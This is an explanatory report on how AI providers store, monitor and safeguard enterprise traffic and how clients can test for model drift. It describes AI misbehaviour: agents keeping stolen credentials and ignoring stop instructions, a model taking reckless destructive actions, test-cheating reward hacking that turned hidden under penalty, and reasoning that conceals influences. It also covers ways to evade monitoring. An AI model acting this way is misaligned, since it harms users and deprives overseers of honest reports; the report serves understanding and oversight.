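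Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent, used in an operation against roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards and agents that carry on after the user has told them to stop. Comparing requests over time can also reveal a stolen login.

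More context can also clear innocent people. The bank's programmers will ask how to break into software as part of their job, and a month of their traffic should make it fairly obvious that the software belongs to the bank.

None of this explains why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues only that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out this gap. If an attacker waits 31 days between steps, the store never holds records of two steps at once, although the monitoring software may keep notes on earlier traffic.

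### From June to December 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards removed and only approved organisations can use it. Clients that already had zero data retention (ZDR) could not keep it for either model. Under ZDR, a provider does not store prompts and answers once it has processed the request.

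Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

The clients' objections were largely practical. A bank that lets another company hold its customers' data may have to notify those customers, change contracts and satisfy its own rules on storing sensitive material. Strict rules also govern who may read some documents, such as privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports. Forrester raised a different concern, linking safety monitoring to "potential government visibility". An authority can demand a prompt only while the provider still stores it.

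Microsoft, which resells Fable, reportedly told its employees the day after the launch not to use it for work. The claim comes from an unsigned web page, Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), and is unconfirmed.

On Bedrock, clients have to give explicit permission for storage before they can use Fable. AWS originally named the permission `provider_data_share`, which suggested that AWS would pass the client's text to Anthropic. By 23 November, AWS had labelled that setting "legacy" and replaced it with `aws_review`, which lets AWS keep the text and have its own staff review it. AWS says it does not share text with developers "today", even for clients who still have the old setting, but does not say whether it ever did.

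OpenAI responded to the same problem on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and offered eligible clients ZDR on Fable until EFS was ready.

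OpenAI had promised to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The white paper seems to have been published too, since OpenAI now refers clients to the paper's Appendix A and to a separate setup guide.

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible clients as a public beta on 23 November. By the end of the month it was available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a small closed test of another system, Private Inference. OpenAI had shown it at its developer conference and expected to release a preview in the autumn. The company has not given a date for a wider launch.

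### The rules by model and platform

What a provider keeps depends on both the model and the company that sells it. The table shows the standard rules in November 2026, before any exemption:

| | Claude Fable | OpenAI's recent GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | All text, for at least 30 days | Monitoring logs that may include text, for up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | All text, for up to 30 days | Flagged text, for up to 30 days |
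| Google Cloud | All text, for up to 30 days | All text, for up to 30 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | All text, for at least 30 days | Microsoft's ordinary abuse monitoring |

Cloud services can therefore store very different amounts of text from the same OpenAI model. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models because it classes them as Advanced AI, while Bedrock stores only the exchanges that a classifier has flagged.

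Anthropic's figure is a minimum. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company automatically deletes the text afterwards, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep the text longer. Anthropic has applied the rule to every new version of Fable and Mythos, most recently version 5.2 on 9 November. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reported that the company decided not to impose a similar rule on its latest Opus model.

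Google has a separate rule for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days and process them into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping pieces of text that software can compare. For clients with a Cloud Master Agreement, Google describes these logs as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards, because they stay inside the client's environment and no person reviews them. A client that sees only the ZDR label might not expect its prompts to be stored for up to a month. Clients also can't encrypt the logs with their own keys.

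#### Who can switch storage on

On Bedrock, a client with a no-storage policy cannot use Fable by accident. AWS ranks its storage settings from `none` through `default` to `aws_review`, and each model has a minimum setting. If the bank has chosen `none` and a programmer calls Fable, the call fails with an error. The bank's administrators can also forbid anyone in the organisation from choosing a more permissive setting.

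AWS applies the setting one Region at a time. On the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, the bank can limit it to a single project, but on `bedrock-runtime` it covers the whole account in that Region. Permission for Fable does not affect models that need no storage, so AWS would still keep nothing from an assistant running on Opus 4.8 in the same account. If AWS sends a request to another Region for processing, it stores the text there, which could matter to a bank that has promised to keep data in Germany.

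Anthropic's own platform has a stricter rule. ZDR is unavailable in any workspace or Azure subscription with access to a Covered Model. If the bank's programmers added Fable to the workspace that the customer assistant uses, the assistant could lose its ZDR too, even if it never called Fable. The bank should give Fable its own workspace.

On Google, someone must accept a safety addendum once for each project. Anyone with the right permission can do so in the console, after confirming that they have authority to bind the organisation. The standard administrator role for Google's AI platform includes this permission, so an engineer with that role could accept the addendum for the bank without asking its lawyers. The bank can avoid this by withholding the permission from most staff.

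### Whether the developer receives the text

AWS says that it does not share stored text with model developers. It gives this assurance on its main site as well as in the separate documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, so the assurance is not limited to Europe. Google says that clients who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let it share prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements can be true because each company is describing its own service.

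The two AWS documents differ slightly on human review. The European one, from early November, mentions possible review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged. The main one says AWS may review text from "any request" to a model such as Fable 5. A bank with strict confidentiality rules should plan for the broader wording.

Google's rule is less clear. Its sharing requirement names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the same document classes all versions of Fable and Mythos as Advanced AI. Google may share text only from those two versions, or it may not have updated the requirement since newer ones came out. Google also says that developers run automated tools on the logged data. They could do this without receiving a copy, because their software can run inside Google's cloud.

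EFS seems to keep a client's traffic from reaching Anthropic. Help Net Security reported that Google runs the EFS safeguards for the Claude models it manages, and that the data never leaves Google's environment. A client without EFS should assume that Anthropic may receive its Fable traffic from Google, and should ask Google to confirm in writing which versions this covers.

### How the two new systems work

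With EFS, the bank first creates storage in its own Amazon or Google account and sets the encryption keys and access rules. When a programmer sends Fable a prompt, Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as before, and the model answers. The system then saves an encrypted copy of the exchange to the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copies.

Monitoring software later looks for patterns across the stored exchanges. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" for the bank. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The bank's security team can fetch the case directly or feed it into the software it uses for other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert, but without the prompts or answers.

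OpenAI's system is similar. A client that wants zero data retention (ZDR) together with Private Safety Processing must set up storage that it controls. OpenAI's software searches the stored text and sends the client a full alert, but sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the client.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
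|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The client's own cloud account | Storage that the client controls |
| Who holds the keys | The client | The client |
| Whose software reads it | Anthropic's; the cloud platform runs it on Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's |
| Who gets the alert | The client, plus a version without text for Anthropic | The client, plus category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who decides what happens | The client investigates; Anthropic keeps its power to enforce its terms | OpenAI; the client can appeal |

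The alerts improve on ordinary abuse monitoring, in which a client may learn only that a platform has detected "suspicious activity". With EFS, the bank's security team could look up the flagged conversations, see that a programmer was testing the bank's own login page, and tell Anthropic. With OpenAI's system, the bank could share the relevant text in an appeal, but OpenAI would already have made its initial decision without reading the conversation.

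Neither system is likely to stop the first harmful answer. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Either way, the software scans text that is already stored, so only the real-time classifiers can prevent an answer from reaching the user. Anthropic has not said how far back the search extends.

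#### Records the client holds but cannot read

The bank's control over its EFS records is limited. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the records may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, but they are in a protected format that the client's own staff can't read directly. Anthropic may have chosen this format because developers often hide a model's full reasoning from clients, though this is a guess.

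Abdullahi nevertheless says the client's security team reviews the flagged conversations. The simplest explanation consistent with both accounts is that the team uses the identifiers in the Safety Case to find the conversations in the client's own logs. If so, a bank that bought EFS but kept no invocation logs would get alerts about conversations it could not read. Before relying on the system, a bank should check that the identifiers in a case match those in its own records.

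EFS also has gaps in its coverage. On Anthropic's platform, Exame reported, it applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for conversations, but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. A bank that uses those features needs to ask where the data from them goes.

### Why "staff cannot read it" differs from "software cannot read it"

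*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that people who send private data to an AI service should know where the provider stores it, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it. Storing the data in the client's own account addresses the first concern well. The provider's use of the data is more complicated, because a promise that employees will not read the text does not cover what the provider's software does with it.

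Encryption protects a stored file from anyone without the key, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the file and read the text to search for signs of an attack. The model also had to read the prompt to answer it. The bank's confidential text therefore passes through the provider's software at least twice, even if no employee sees it. The bank benefits from a limit on what the monitoring software discloses, since it reports a category of harm and not the text that led to it.

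That limit depends on the software working as described. A faulty or compromised scanner could send out more than it should, and the bank has no copy of the code to inspect. EFS is also less private than zero data retention (ZDR), under which nobody stores the text after the request. With EFS, 30 days of text stay in the bank's account, where the monitoring software can read them and an intruder could try to. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* therefore goes too far when it advertises EFS as giving clients "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

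#### Private Inference

OpenAI is testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and answers from the company even while its machines process them. According to iXBT, it uses confidential computing, which runs calculations inside a protected area of the hardware. Apple handles Siri's cloud requests in a similar way.

Encrypted storage protects text only while it is at rest. Confidential computing also protects it in the machine's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the server can't read it. Remote attestation lets the client check which software the server is running before sending a prompt. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement, which the client compares with the value for an approved version. If somebody has changed the software, the values don't match.

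The client still has to know that the approved version is a good one. If it includes a safety classifier, that classifier will, by design, read the bank's prompts inside the protected area. Attestation can show that the software hasn't been swapped, but someone has to examine the code to learn what it detects and reports. Every update needs the same examination.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that these methods can provide guarantees that are stronger than company policy alone and that others can audit. He has an interest in the argument because he leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, but he also lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. An appeal is hard to decide if the company's staff can't see what happened. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report on the November test, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical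 details, the customers involved or the price.

### What the client gains, and what the developer keeps

The most certain benefit of EFS is that the bank has custody of the records. It decides who can open the storage, can log each access, and does not have to add Anthropic to the list of companies that store its customers' data. Anthropic explains that in a related key scheme, for chats and files stored in its products, the client's cloud provider records every use of the client's key. If EFS produces similar records, the bank could see when the scanner read its data, but not what the scanner was looking for.

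The bank could also withdraw the key, which would make the stored text unreadable. But that would disable the monitoring that its access to Fable depends on, so Anthropic would presumably end that access.

With EFS, the bank's own reviewers are the first people to see a flagged conversation. This matters because they know the bank's business and already have permission to see its data. The bank also has to do the work of reviewing alerts, and Help Net Security told clients that the queue "is now yours to staff". The storage costs are likely to be small. Even if the bank sent all its assistant's requests to Fable, 30 days of text would take up only about 300 GB. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS. The cloud platform charges for storage and for reading, writing and moving the data. Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what clients already pay for cloud storage.

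Anthropic still writes the detection rules. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. The client receives the results of the provider's own monitoring of its model's behaviour, which neither ordinary abuse monitoring nor a harm filter quite offers. But the client can't add its own categories, such as wrong answers about fees.

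Anthropic also keeps control of the real-time classifiers. According to Forrester, Fable's classifiers can block questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Anthropic told clients in June that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The bank's programmers would probably see it more often, since they routinely ask about security flaws, and holding the keys to the stored text would not prevent it.

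#### Who may use the arrangements, and for how long

Both developers decide which clients qualify. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) says that clients must submit a form for Anthropic to confirm their eligibility, and that submitting it does not guarantee access. A small company that can't get EFS has to accept the standard 30-day rule or choose another model.

Anthropic offers temporary ZDR on Fable only for a client's "own internal business applications". The bank's use of Fable for programming might qualify, but its customer assistant probably would not. Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. Under AWS's early November rules, temporary ZDR on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A bank that relies on it there has little time left to set up EFS.

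OpenAI has kept similar powers. It may make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular clients, provided it notifies them in writing beforehand. It then has two alternatives:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted text on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review, unless the law requires otherwise.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers have flagged and let its staff read it. It reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

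OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing in August "so we can continue to offer ZDR" (zero data retention). According to the documentation, this offer is conditional. A client that relies on it to promise its own customers zero retention should have a plan in case OpenAI gives notice of a change. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images from any client for human review if software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

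### Endorsements and missing evidence

Large clients have welcomed EFS. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", Help Net Security reported. Scott DePasquale runs the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. He said eight of its members had worked with Anthropic to define who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Cisco's Omar Santos praised the balance between safety and control of data.

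These people know what regulated companies need, so their support is good evidence that data custody was an obstacle, but much weaker evidence that the system detects misuse well. Sharma's comment came out with the September announcement, almost twelve weeks before the public beta opened. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security described these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. Abdullahi names three companies that tried EFS in private testing (Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe), but reports no results from them.

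The endorsement of OpenAI's system has the same limits. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), Zach Powers, security chief of the healthcare software company Abridge, praised OpenAI for listening to its customers but did not assess how well the system worked.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had not explained how it would deal with false positives. Neither company's original announcement gives a detection rate or an error rate, or cites an independent audit of the scanning software. OpenAI's white paper should help specialists judge the design, but it doesn't prove that the running system matches that design. To verify this, an outside auditor would have to inspect the software and its outputs, or clients would need attestation of the kind Tetali describes.

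The bank could add this monitoring to its routine tests by agreeing with the provider on a harmless series of requests, spread over several days and accounts, that should trigger an alert. A successful test still wouldn't show how many real attacks the software misses.

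## Hidden reasoning and unannounced changes to the model

An invocation log may not show why a bank's assistant starts to answer a familiar question differently. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has no grounds to complain about an overdraft fee, although the month before it encouraged customers in the same position to complain. A complete log contains both prompts and both answers word for word, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at either answer or whether the developer changed something in between.

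### What a complete log leaves out

| Missing from the log | What the client usually gets instead |
|---|---|
| The model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while it produces an answer | Nothing |
| The full reasoning text | A summary, an encrypted block or both |
| The developer's own instructions and classifiers | Sometimes a notice that a classifier has acted |
| The exact version and settings | A model name, which can stay the same while the service behind it changes |

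Developers can examine the internal state of their own models, but a client that receives only text can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, describes cases where the model took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Researchers who examined its internal state in these cases found signs that it represented the actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

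The developer's own instructions can matter just as much. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions for its chat product, claude.ai. A bank that calls the model from its own program writes its own standing instructions, so it would not get that fix automatically. Its logs would show poor answers to distressed customers, but not the instructions that improved the answers on claude.ai.

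### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

All three developers withhold the raw reasoning of their main commercial models. A client of OpenAI's Responses interface can ask for a summary of the reasoning and for an encrypted block, which it sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Only OpenAI's systems can decrypt the block.

Anthropic began returning summaries instead of full reasoning with its Claude 4 models in 2025. It also attaches an encrypted "signature" that serves the same purpose as OpenAI's block. Google's Gemini interface offers "thought summaries" and encrypted "thought signatures". The defaults vary by model, so a bank that wants summaries in its log should check that it has requested them.

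The bank can store the encrypted blocks, but it can't read them when a customer complains. It still pays for the hidden text, because the developers charge for the tokens the model used to reason, not for the shorter summary. If the assistant's reasoning on a fee dispute drops from 2,000 tokens to 100, the bank knows that something has changed, but it can't tell from the count alone whether the answers are worse.

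A client that runs an open model, such as DeepSeek's R1, on its own machines can read the model's full reasoning, but it still has to decide how much of that reasoning to believe.

### How far to trust reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can leave out what determined its answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

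The bank's assistant could have the same problem. Suppose an employee has noted on a customer's file that she "complains about everything", and this makes the assistant less willing to support her complaint. Its written reasoning might discuss only the fee table. The models in the experiment are old and the hints were artificial, so the bank shouldn't treat 25% as the rate for its own assistant. But the result does show that reasoning with no sign of improper influence is only weak evidence that the decision was free of it.

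Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. Its plan to cheat often appeared explicitly in its reasoning. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that was given only the actions caught 60%.

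The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for such statements. It kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have to be careful about how they train the reasoning if they want it to remain useful. Somewhat reassuringly, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have more trouble hiding their intentions when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning. However, a model can probably answer an overdraft question without it.

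Reasoning text seems to have become less useful in more recent models. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also found that the model did not always mention that it was aware of being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. These admissions are fairly credible because neither company gains commercially from making them about its best models.

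Summarising the reasoning can lose more information, perhaps the only revealing sentence among three hundred. The bank can reasonably search summaries for leads, such as a mention of the wrong loan contract, but it shouldn't present a summary to a customer or a regulator as the reason for a decision.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it would deliberately give worse help with some requests without telling the user. Anthropic's launch announcement described the classifiers that openly pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's output to train another). The announcement did not mention a further safeguard against requests for help with building frontier AI models.

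Anthropic disclosed that one on page 13 of the system card, a safety document of 319 pages. According to the original wording, which thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable would not switch to another model. Anthropic would instead limit its effectiveness by methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
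- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or selected weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and leaves the rest alone.

A client's invocation log would have looked normal, with the prompt as the client wrote it, the name Fable 5, and a fluent answer.

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the same share of traffic. A company that trains large models could have been affected far more often than this average, while a bank's customer assistant was probably not affected at all. Anthropic does not appear to have published a count of the requests it actually weakened.

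#### The objections and the reversal

Researchers objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported fears that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "misaligned". According to robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv pointed out that if an experiment fails, a researcher who received a silently weakened answer can't tell whether to blame the idea, the code or the provider.

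Anthropic backed down within two days, apologising and telling the press that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. On 11 June Anthropic also revised the system card and recorded the change in a list at the front. The new passage gives no estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affects.

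In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with few false positives. In the full announcement, reproduced by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved it.

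The critics learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it, though obscurely. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. But nobody seems to have detected the safeguard from Fable's answers, so the episode is no evidence that clients would catch one the developer never mentioned.

#### What a client sees now

A program that calls Fable directly does not switch models unless its programmers have set this up. According to the system card, Anthropic instead blocks the request and returns the category of reason for the block. If the client has opted in to switching on Anthropic's side, the response records that another model answered.

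The bank's programmers still have to read these fields. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, and shows the refusal in a separate "stop reason". Software that checks only the code could record the block as a normal call. The classifiers also examine files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a programmer who asks an innocent question could trigger a block because of a file she attached.

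Similar switching has since spread beyond Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes it for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including for requests about developing frontier models.

### One model name, several behaviours

Even visible safeguards can change the responses users get under the same model name. The day after Fable's launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to Opus. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally, presumably because Anthropic had adjusted a classifier.

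On 6 August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own services, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". For a time, two clients could therefore send the same biology question to the same version of Fable and get answers from different models, depending on where they had bought access. At launch, the fallback model was Opus 4.8 for every category, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 for biology.

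Faults can also change a model's behaviour. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that from 5 August 2025 it had sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service. A later change to how it distributed traffic increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's own tests had not caught the drop in quality that users were reporting.

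#### Pinning a version

A client can remove one source of change by pinning the model version. A pinned name refers to a single release and often includes its date, whereas an alias such as "latest" moves to each new release. The developer commits to keeping the model weights the same under a pinned name, but not necessarily the classifiers, servers or software around the model. Developers also retire old versions, so a client can't stay on one forever.

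Pinning is also useful as a test. The bank could send the same questions to a pinned version and to the alias on the same day, and compare both with last month's results:

| Pinned version | Alias | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | The new release |
| Worse | Worse | Something both share, such as a classifier, the bank's own instructions or its fee database |
| Worse | Unchanged | The servers or settings used for the older version |

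The bank should repeat its test with the search system switched off and a fixed set of documents in the prompt. If the answers recover, the fault is probably in the search system and not in the model.

### Testing for change from outside

To find out whether the assistant has changed, the bank needs a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for marking the answers. A prompt might ask whether a particular customer can repay a loan early without a fee. The answer passes if it gives the 1% fee in her contract and fails otherwise. The bank runs the test when it first approves the model, keeps the results and repeats the test on a schedule.

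Suppose 95% of answers passed in September and 88% pass now. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so a fall might be chance. For two independent samples of the same size $n$, with pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average pass rate $\bar p$, the usual test is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is 0.915. With 100 prompts in each sample,

$$z = \frac{0.07}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.915 \times 0.085 / 100}} \approx \frac{0.07}{0.039} \approx 1.8$$

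If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one comparison in 13, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 prompts in each sample, the same fall gives $z \approx 3.5$, which would happen by chance about four times in 10,000, so the bank would have strong evidence of a change.

Sample size also affects how often the bank would notice a real fall in the pass rate. If the true rate dropped from 95% to 88%, a comparison with 100 prompts in each sample would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 only about 43% of the time. With 250 prompts in each sample the chance is about 80%, and with 400 it is about 95%. For an 80% chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 95% to 93%, the bank would need about 2,200 prompts in each sample.

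The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, so it suits a bank that draws fresh prompts each time from the same large pool. If the bank reuses the same prompts, it can compare the results one by one and get more evidence from a small set. Suppose 100 prompts are tested twice, and eight that passed now fail while one that failed now passes, so the pass rate again falls from 95% to 88%. If nothing had changed, new failures and new passes would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a change than the independent comparison gave with the same number of prompts.

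#### Mistakes that imitate drift

The 400 prompts should ask about different things. If they are 40 questions reworded ten times each, one wrong fact may make the model fail all ten versions of a question, so the set provides much less information than 400 separate questions.

If another AI model marks the answers, that model can change too. The bank should keep the September answers and have the current marker grade them again alongside the new ones. If the old answers now also score 88%, the marker has changed and the assistant may be fine.

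Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A bank that tests weekly and investigates every $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction can expect two or three false alarms a year. A threshold of 3 would cut this to about one in seven years but would miss smaller changes. The bank could use the lower threshold to trigger a second, larger test and investigate only if that one confirms the change.

### What audits of model interfaces have found

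The first well-known study of drift shows how easily a test can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on a test of whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime.

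A revised edition of the study added numbers that weren't prime, and the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. The study also found that far less of the June version's code ran without editing, largely because the newer model put formatting marks around it. In both cases the model's behaviour had changed, which matters to a client whose software expects a certain format, but the model had not necessarily become less able. A bank that tested an assistant only on loans with an early repayment fee would repeat the flaw in the original prime test, because an assistant that always said "yes, there is a fee" would score 100%.

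Later work looked for substitution, in which a provider serves a different or altered model under the advertised name. For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected repeated answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would produce. With about ten answers per prompt, their best method detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. They tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's own release.

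This method needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but a client can't download Claude or GPT. For those models, the client can only compare current answers with ones it collected earlier. This can reveal a change, but not whether the model was originally the one advertised.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examines how providers could defeat such tests by using a compressed version of the model, substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognising test questions and sending those to the genuine model. Tests that relied only on the text of answers were unreliable against subtle changes and providers that adapted. The bank can make its test harder to recognise by using its own questions instead of published ones and sending them through the assistant's normal account at normal times.

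Checks work better with log probabilities, which are the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens. A model may begin its answer with "Yes" on two consecutive days but give that word a probability of 99% on the first day and 70% on the second. Chauvin and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), detected very small changes to a model by requesting a single token many times and tracking the average scores. Many interfaces don't return these scores, particularly for reasoning models.

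None of these studies shows that Amazon, Microsoft or Google secretly replaces the closed models it sells with other models. The faults and classifier updates at Anthropic are better documented reasons for a client's results to change.

### What an outside test cannot reveal

A test result doesn't identify the cause of a change. A fall from 95% to 88% might come from a new classifier, a misconfigured server or an employee who edited the bank's instructions. The bank can rule out its own changes and compare pinned versions, but after that it has to ask the provider.

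Tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, or 100 a day on the bank's traffic. A random sample of 400 prompts has a 96% chance of including none of those requests. Even if all 400 answers pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 requests a day.

The original Fable safeguard would have been almost impossible to catch this way. A test set of 400 prompts that matched Fable's average traffic would have had an 89% chance of including no affected request. A bank's own test set would have been even less likely to include one, since it would hardly contain questions about how to train a frontier model. To find a safeguard like this, a tester has to suspect it first, write many prompts on the subject it covers, and compare the answers with those from a model that lacks the safeguard, which a client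 can't normally obtain.

### Why developers withhold this information

Developers worry most that a competitor could collect a model's full reasoning on millions of questions and train its own model to imitate it, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and it warns that the copies might lack safeguards. It treats attempts to extract even Fable's summarised thinking as distillation, so an auditor at the bank who repeatedly asked Fable to write out its reasoning might trigger the classifier.

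OpenAI gave another reason for hiding the reasoning when it introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if the company hasn't trained the model to make that text presentable. If customers could read everything, OpenAI would be under pressure to remove offensive or embarrassing passages. Baker and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since the model they penalised learned to hide its plans. But hiding the reasoning also prevents clients from checking it themselves, so that the developer can monitor it better.

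With safeguards, the concern is the probing that Anthropic cited in the Fable case. The company charges for some blocked requests, including those about frontier AI development, to make coordinated attempts more expensive. But hiding a safeguard completely can harm honest clients, who may rely on weakened work without knowing it. The current arrangement seems a sensible compromise. The client learns that a classifier acted and in which category, but not the exact rule.

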